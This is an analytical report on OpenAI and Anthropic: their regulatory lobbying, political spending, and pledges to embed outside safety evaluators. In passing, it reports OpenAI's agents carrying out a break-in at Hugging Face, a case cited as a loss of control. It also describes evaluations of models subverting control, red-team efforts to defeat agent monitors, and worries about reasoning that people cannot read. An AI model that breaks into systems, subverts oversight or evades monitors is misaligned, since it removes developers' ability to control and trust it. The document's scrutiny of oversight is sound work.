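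Amodei's proposal of 30 November, which would let an agency stop training, contrasts with Anthropic's draft bill. He changed his mind about a slowdown because today's models, unlike those of 2023, can act in the world and deceive people. That would also be a good reason to let governments act before any harm occurs, but he would have to apply it to the draft bill as well as to his essay.

Anthropic's record on SB 53 is clearly better than OpenAI's. It endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, days before legislators passed it, while OpenAI was asking for other agreements to count in the bill's place. The endorsement was a small sacrifice, however, because SB 53 mostly required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and Anthropic was already publishing a framework. Its record on the RAISE Act is weaker. When New York's legislature passed that bill in June 2025, Anthropic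 had taken no official position, and its co-founder Jack Clark worried that the fines could hurt smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors answered that it did not apply to smaller companies.

The table compares the two companies on measures where both took a position.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Opposed it before the final vote | Obtained amendments, then gave qualified support before the final vote |
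| SB 53 (California, signed in 2025) | Asked for other agreements to count instead, supported the law later | Endorsed it before the final vote |
| RAISE Act (New York, signed in 2025) | Supported it after the governor had negotiated changes | Expressed doubts when it passed, supported it later |
| Senate talks on a federal bill (2026) | Most supportive | Sceptical |

Amodei also opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, although the White House favoured it and it would have spared Anthropic a good deal of regulation. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Amodei had taken his position weeks earlier, when the outcome was still uncertain, so it was riskier than the lopsided vote makes it look.

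### What happened in Congress

The two main federal efforts of 2026 each combined new duties for developers with limits on state law. This makes a company's support hard to interpret, because it may want the duties, the limits or both.

In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft in June and then split it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would pre-empt state laws on how developers build AI models, and that this pre-emption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. On 23 July the two members introduced the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For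 AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the act would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", but would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting.

Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a plan being negotiated in the Senate by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions, and could send in government auditors. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model, and a ban on states enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

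*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks. Anthropic was sceptical, as were Democrats and AI safety groups, who said the talks risked letting the industry police itself. OpenAI leaned towards the measure that safety campaigners considered weak within a week of calling for strong regulation. But *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the Senate bill as the most likely route to action that year, so a company that wanted some law quickly could have chosen it. Anthropic may have held out for a stricter law, or for one closer to its own draft.

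Neither bill became law in 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. The Democrats then won both chambers. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described the states as still acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

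On 14 September, Trump suggested that he would not sign a federal AI law, and OpenAI backed the audit requirement the next day. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all of them vote, so even the new majority would need many Republican votes. While Trump opposes new rules, a company can support a strict federal bill without much risk of having to obey it. State bills are a better test of commitment because some governors have been willing to sign them.

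### Google and Meta

Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047. In March 2025 Google, like OpenAI, asked the White House to support pre-emption of state laws on frontier models. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it, when praising it required no sacrifice. Hassabis's proposal for a standards body is more ambitious than anything in Google's earlier lobbying, but it does not show that Google, the parent of the company he runs, would support a bill.

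Both companies also belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for its members. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act. A trade association lets a company oppose a bill without doing so under its own name. Some members may not have agreed with CCIA about SB 5, so critics can ask Google and Meta whether they did.

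### Company money and personal money

Some of the largest sums went to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, was founded in August 2025 and supports light federal regulation that would override state laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the group's biggest named donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

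The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the network spent $8 million against him and that he lost the Democratic primary in June. That same month, OpenAI, whose president had given money to the network, listed the RAISE Act among the laws it supported.

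The money was Brockman's own, and a company is not responsible for every political donation its staff make. But Brockman helps to run OpenAI and speaks for it on this subject, most recently in the statement he wrote with Altman on 30 November. Transformer reported that Senator Cynthia Lummis said he also agreed with her about a bill giving AI companies immunity from some lawsuits. Legislators considering OpenAI's support for a law could reasonably wonder whether its president would fund a campaign against them for passing it.

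Public records may be incomplete. Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. None of this shows that OpenAI contributed, but outsiders cannot rule it out from the list of named donors alone.

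In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First, which supports candidates who favour stricter regulation. Amodei is also among the group's funders. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterm elections, including $15 million to support Bores. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First also transferred $3 million to a committee backing Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Wiener won a seat in Congress. These gifts are consistent with what Anthropic says about regulation, which is some evidence that the company is sincere. They are also consistent with the charge of regulatory capture, since the company may gain from the laws these candidates would pass.

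Meta also spent company money, but to oppose stricter state rules. Starting in 2025, it put tens of millions of dollars into its own political committees, including one for California. Meta had said less than OpenAI about wanting regulation, so its spending contradicts fewer of its public statements.

The number of winners is a poor measure of how much influence the money bought. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom ten won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats. It also spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina. By The Intercept's count, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general-election races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes the committees as changing tactics in the face of a bipartisan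 backlash.

In September Brockman backed out of giving the network another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. This is the best sign that the money had begun to match OpenAI's new position, but it is ambiguous. The network's support was by then embarrassing some candidates, so an investor who cared only about results might also have stopped. Brockman had given elsewhere too. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the couple's total at $50 million, mostly for Republican campaigns. The network carried on, announcing $2 million for Republican Senate candidates on 16 September, a week after Lehane's statement.

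### Telling a change of mind from opportunism

OpenAI asked for strict rules in 2023, voluntary ones in 2025 and strict ones again in 2026. An opportunist would have done the same, since the public was alarmed in 2023 and 2026, and a new administration wanted less regulation in 2025. An honest company might also have done this if it grew more confident in its safeguards and then saw them fail. The difference would show in what else the company did each time it changed position.

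A company that has honestly changed its mind has little reason to hide its old view, because people need to know that view to understand the change. It can also name the evidence that persuaded it, and that evidence should bear on the rule. Its lobbyists should stop making the old arguments, including in meetings and through trade associations. The company should also keep to its new position when a bill is close to passing and it could still stop or weaken it. An opportunist can imitate the first two signs with a well-written statement, but the last two are harder to imitate because they mean giving up a chance to avoid the rule.

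| | OpenAI on mandatory rules | Anthropic on slowing or stopping development |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges its old position | In part, without naming the bills or any lobbying against them | Yes on slowing down, where Amodei described his view in 2023 |
| Names new evidence | Yes, though not the Hugging Face break-in | Yes, including the break-in |
| Has changed its lobbying | In part, with support for audits in Massachusetts and a tougher law in California | In part, since its draft bill would send the government to court before blocking a model |
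| Has held its position near a decisive vote | Not yet on a federal bill | Not yet on a federal bill, though it supported SB 53 before the final vote |

Anthropic does better on the first two. Neither company has yet faced a close vote in Congress on the strictest measure it says it wants. OpenAI has changed its position more often, so it needs more evidence that its latest change will last. It could easily provide some by publishing its past letters on the four California bills and saying which arguments it no longer accepts.

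The next test may be the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would change the bill's limit on state law to floor pre-emption, which lets stricter state rules survive. For example, if the federal law gave developers 30 days to report a serious incident, a state could still require a report within 15, whereas the original version could displace the state's deadline. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

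OpenAI has asked for closer monitoring of that kind of research, but it also said in June that a federal framework should displace state laws on the same risks. Trahan's version of the bill would give it the monitoring without most of the relief from state law. If OpenAI supports that version while the votes are still uncertain, it will have given up much of what it asked the White House for in March 2025. If it asks for the old limit on state laws back, legislators will know that it wanted that relief more than the monitoring.

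## One pledge at two companies: outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Congress has not yet tested either company with a close vote, but on 12 September both made a promise they could keep without a new law. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Altman replied that "we will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, which reprints a Guardian report. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November, 65 days after the pledge.

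Outsiders can rarely compare a leader and a follower this easily. The two promises share a date and most of their wording, and METR now works with both companies.

### What employee-like access would require

The access evaluators need depends on what they have to find out. In a passage of the September essay that The Indian Express quotes, Amodei says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. If a company requires staff to report within a day any sign of deception in a new model, the written policy proves only that the rule exists. To learn whether staff follow it, an evaluator has to read incident records and internal messages and talk to engineers, including some whom management would not have picked.

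METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, ran into this difficulty when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Evaluators who visit once and read what the company gives them could easily miss such gaps.

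Outside evaluators may also have too much to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or hard to understand.

In October METR proposed its own standards, saying that people studying an unreleased model should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions. On 14 October, according to CNA, METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter with similar demands and a request for protection from retaliation.

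*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Amodei's pledge on the day he made it and described the arrangement as permanent. The length of access matters because a resident evaluator can notice when a company drops a safety practice a year later, after journalists have lost interest.

Both companies also promised the evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei said in September that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But OpenAI also wanted developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing began. So by the end of September, OpenAI was describing narrower access than a new employee has, since a new employee does not negotiate access to the company's systems one question at a time.

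### METR's team at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, rather than METR. Anthropic and Faculty had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

The October announcement gave METR the leading role. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the task of making models do what their developers intend.

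METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto the findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted text.

Those categories cover customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, meaning the design of the network itself. CNA describes them as off limits to METR, while UA.News describes them as material that Anthropic can remove from reports. The difference matters most for architecture, because some researchers worry about designs that let a model reason in a form people cannot read. An evaluator who could not see the design might notice that a model had become harder to monitor but be unable to explain why.

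METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

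As written, METR's terms are close to what Amodei promised, since they cover the company's practices and incidents as well as its models. Amodei wrote in November that work with the embedded evaluators had begun.

### Four assignments at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations and gave each a separate task.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has published the most detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, under control. thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

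- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will see material including relevant code and data and the records of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Apollo can also query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical obstacles, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

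The terms for talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo talks to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

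Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, but Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo could report OpenAI's refusal and explain how that limited Apollo's conclusions. Readers would know that information was missing, but not how serious the omission was.

METR's task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on the assessment's scope.

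Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027 on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, and will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is not in a good position to audit training that it helps to debug.

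The table lists the main terms. Apollo's terms come largely from its own announcement, and the others come from press and blog accounts of the companies' posts.

| Evaluator | Task | Length | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Ongoing | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions |
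| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | One review | Not specified | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Four months | Employees whom OpenAI approves | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | Not specified | Not specified | After redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | Six weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Nothing on internal-only models |
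| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Not specified | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings |

### Whether OpenAI did the same

Few outside OpenAI think these terms amount to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. She asked listeners to imagine being an employee without Slack who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

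thezvi makes a more basic objection, which is that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had put that job first. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, called METR's assignment extremely narrow, but he considers the projects reasonable as a first step. OpenAI itself says in a footnote that the assignment is less expansive than METR's own proposal. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which is a reason to check its claims, but the main ones match Apollo's published terms.

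The limits could also affect the results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nightingale researchers had warned that Apollo might be unable to determine definitively whether OpenAI's models can work against their users. An inconclusive report would still be useful if it named the missing evidence, which Apollo has secured the right to do.

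OpenAI's announcement cited a different promise from the one Altman made. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments "support our commitments under the White House Accord", and thezvi notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. The Accord calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how companies should arrange it, so OpenAI's programme may satisfy the Accord while falling well short of the pledge.

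In response, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they have a procedure for getting OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

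Ahmad's point deserves some weight, because Apollo may learn more from checkpoints and reward records than from staff messages about whether a model learned to deceive during a training run. A narrow assignment with deep access can find faults that a broader one misses, but this argument defends a different programme from the one Altman promised.

The lack of standards is a weaker excuse. Altman promised to do the same as Anthropic, and Anthropic's terms with METR had been public for a month when OpenAI announced its own. OpenAI could have copied them or explained which ones it found unworkable. For now, OpenAI can fairly answer that the programme is only a first phase, and outsiders can test that answer when Transluce's follow-on is due in early 2027.

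OpenAI has so far kept part of its promise. Its programme goes beyond symbolic adoption because outside researchers will see unreleased models and training records.

### The negotiations over publication

The Indian Express cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, shortly before Anthropic announced more generous terms. If so, Anthropic was still asking for editorial control after Amodei had publicly renounced it.

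Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

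One of the sources said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Reuters published its story the following week, so the story cannot have caused the change, although the company may have known that reporters were asking. The evaluators had also been pressing for better terms. An outsider can't tell which of these mattered, or whether Anthropic had opened with a position it expected to give up.

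The companies feared, with some reason, that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, since the facts that reveal a model's dangers can also reveal how a developer built it. METR says it had two security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and they later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a company about to give METR internal access could reasonably ask for precautions.

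Some of the precautions under discussion would weaken the evaluations. One would have company employees watch the evaluators at work, which would make a private conversation with a worried engineer nearly impossible. Another would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but leave fewer people able to compare developers from the inside.

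### A small team chosen by the company it examines

Six people may be too few, even with good access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but Krell points out that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

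OpenAI is open to the same complaint. Apollo's six people will put in two person-years of work over their four months there, while METR's six at Anthropic would put in six person-years over twelve months. OpenAI has three other assessors, so the total effort at the two companies may be closer than that. Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so lack of money is unlikely to be keeping the team at six.

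Anthropic chose its own evaluator, and a larger team would not change that. Even without the social ties between METR and AI companies, an evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to avoid offending it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anybody says so.

METR and Redwood have described this pressure themselves. They stood by their report on the Hugging Face break-in and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions when they edited it after OpenAI's comments. But they also said they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report. That report concerned OpenAI. METR has more access to lose at Anthropic, so the pressure there could be stronger.

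Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish, so their silence doesn't show that they found no problems. SecureBio, for example, might finish a critical review and be unable to release it. Anthropic could also add several partners to that tier and advertise a growing number of outside evaluators without giving anyone except METR the access Amodei promised.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

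In October, three former OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, published a letter to the company's safety leadership. OpenAI had dismissed them the week before. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood. According to the letter, Wang coined the term "pacing".

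Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call it no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak wrote that the company gave him only one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. All three believe the stated reasons were pretexts.

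OpenAI denies this. It said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a staff memo the company released, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The letter asked OpenAI to honour its pledge on embedded evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models are doing, and to let its safety researchers keep talking openly with outsiders. thezvi, who sides with the researchers, points out that OpenAI's stated strong agreement is little evidence of its real view, because the company would have said the same if it disagreed. He accepts that an employer can have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its case against former staff.

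Outsiders lack the evidence to decide who is right, but the dispute matters for the pledge either way. Evaluators depend on employees telling them where to look. If OpenAI dismissed people for talking to METR, others will keep quiet. Even if it dismissed them for real breaches, employees who have heard only vague explanations may keep quiet because they do not know where the limits are. The researchers' letter therefore also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear written rules would help whatever the reason for the dismissals.

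Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors in November. He also complained about auditors' access. In a post that thezvi reproduces, he wrote that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's promise. When OpenAI published the terms, Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Both men have inside knowledge of the subject and a grievance against the company. The published terms support their view that OpenAI has given less than Altman promised, but not necessarily Korbak's view of its intentions.

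### Comparing a leader with a follower

Anthropic has so far kept its promise more fully than OpenAI, and sooner. Two companies are too few to establish that leaders are more sincere than followers. If half of all developers would honour such a pledge in full, whether they led or followed, chance alone would still produce a leader that delivered and a follower that fell short in a quarter of such pairs.

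Anthropic also chose what to promise. METR lists four pieces of work on Anthropic in the year before the pledge, three of them reviews of the company's risk reports. For the fourth, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents. Anthropic could therefore propose a form of oversight it had already tried, and Altman accepted the proposal within hours.

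The dates make the leader look better for the same reason. Anthropic took 33 days after an announcement whose timing it chose. If it had started preparing on 11 August, it would have taken 65 days in all, the same as OpenAI. OpenAI would have had a similar head start only if it had been planning its own programme before Amodei's essay appeared.

OpenAI already had some experience with outside evaluation, however. In *strengthening safety with external testing* (November 2025), the company described outside assessment as a protection against self-confirmation. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing an open model that autumn and evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before the Hugging Face investigation. On 22 October METR published a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring much like the one at Anthropic. One person from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks on it and, as at Anthropic,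 found several new weaknesses. For limited, well-defined tasks, the two companies gave outsiders similar opportunities, although Anthropic did so seven months earlier.

The two companies' circumstances also differed. OpenAI's agents had carried out the Hugging Face break-in, and California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A company in that position has reason to invite outsiders in to restore trust, but its lawyers will worry about internal messages those outsiders might quote. A company that had made the pledge first might have restricted access just as much if it faced the same lawsuit.

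Including more companies would improve the comparison, but Google, Meta and xAI did not make the same promise. They signed the White House Accord, which lets each company decide what independent evaluation involves, and Musk made no pledge on xAI's behalf in his post backing Amodei. Outsiders can fairly ask all three what access they will give evaluators, but cannot accuse them of breaking a promise of employee-like access.

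The work has barely begun. By 23 November METR had listed no report under the name of either embedded programme. It had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but these continued a series that predates the pledge, so they are little evidence of what the embedded team adds. Apollo did not say when its pilot would start, but if it began no earlier than the announcement, it will run until at least mid-March 2027. Outsiders cannot tell how well the rights to publish work in practice until one of these teams reports something its host would rather have kept private.
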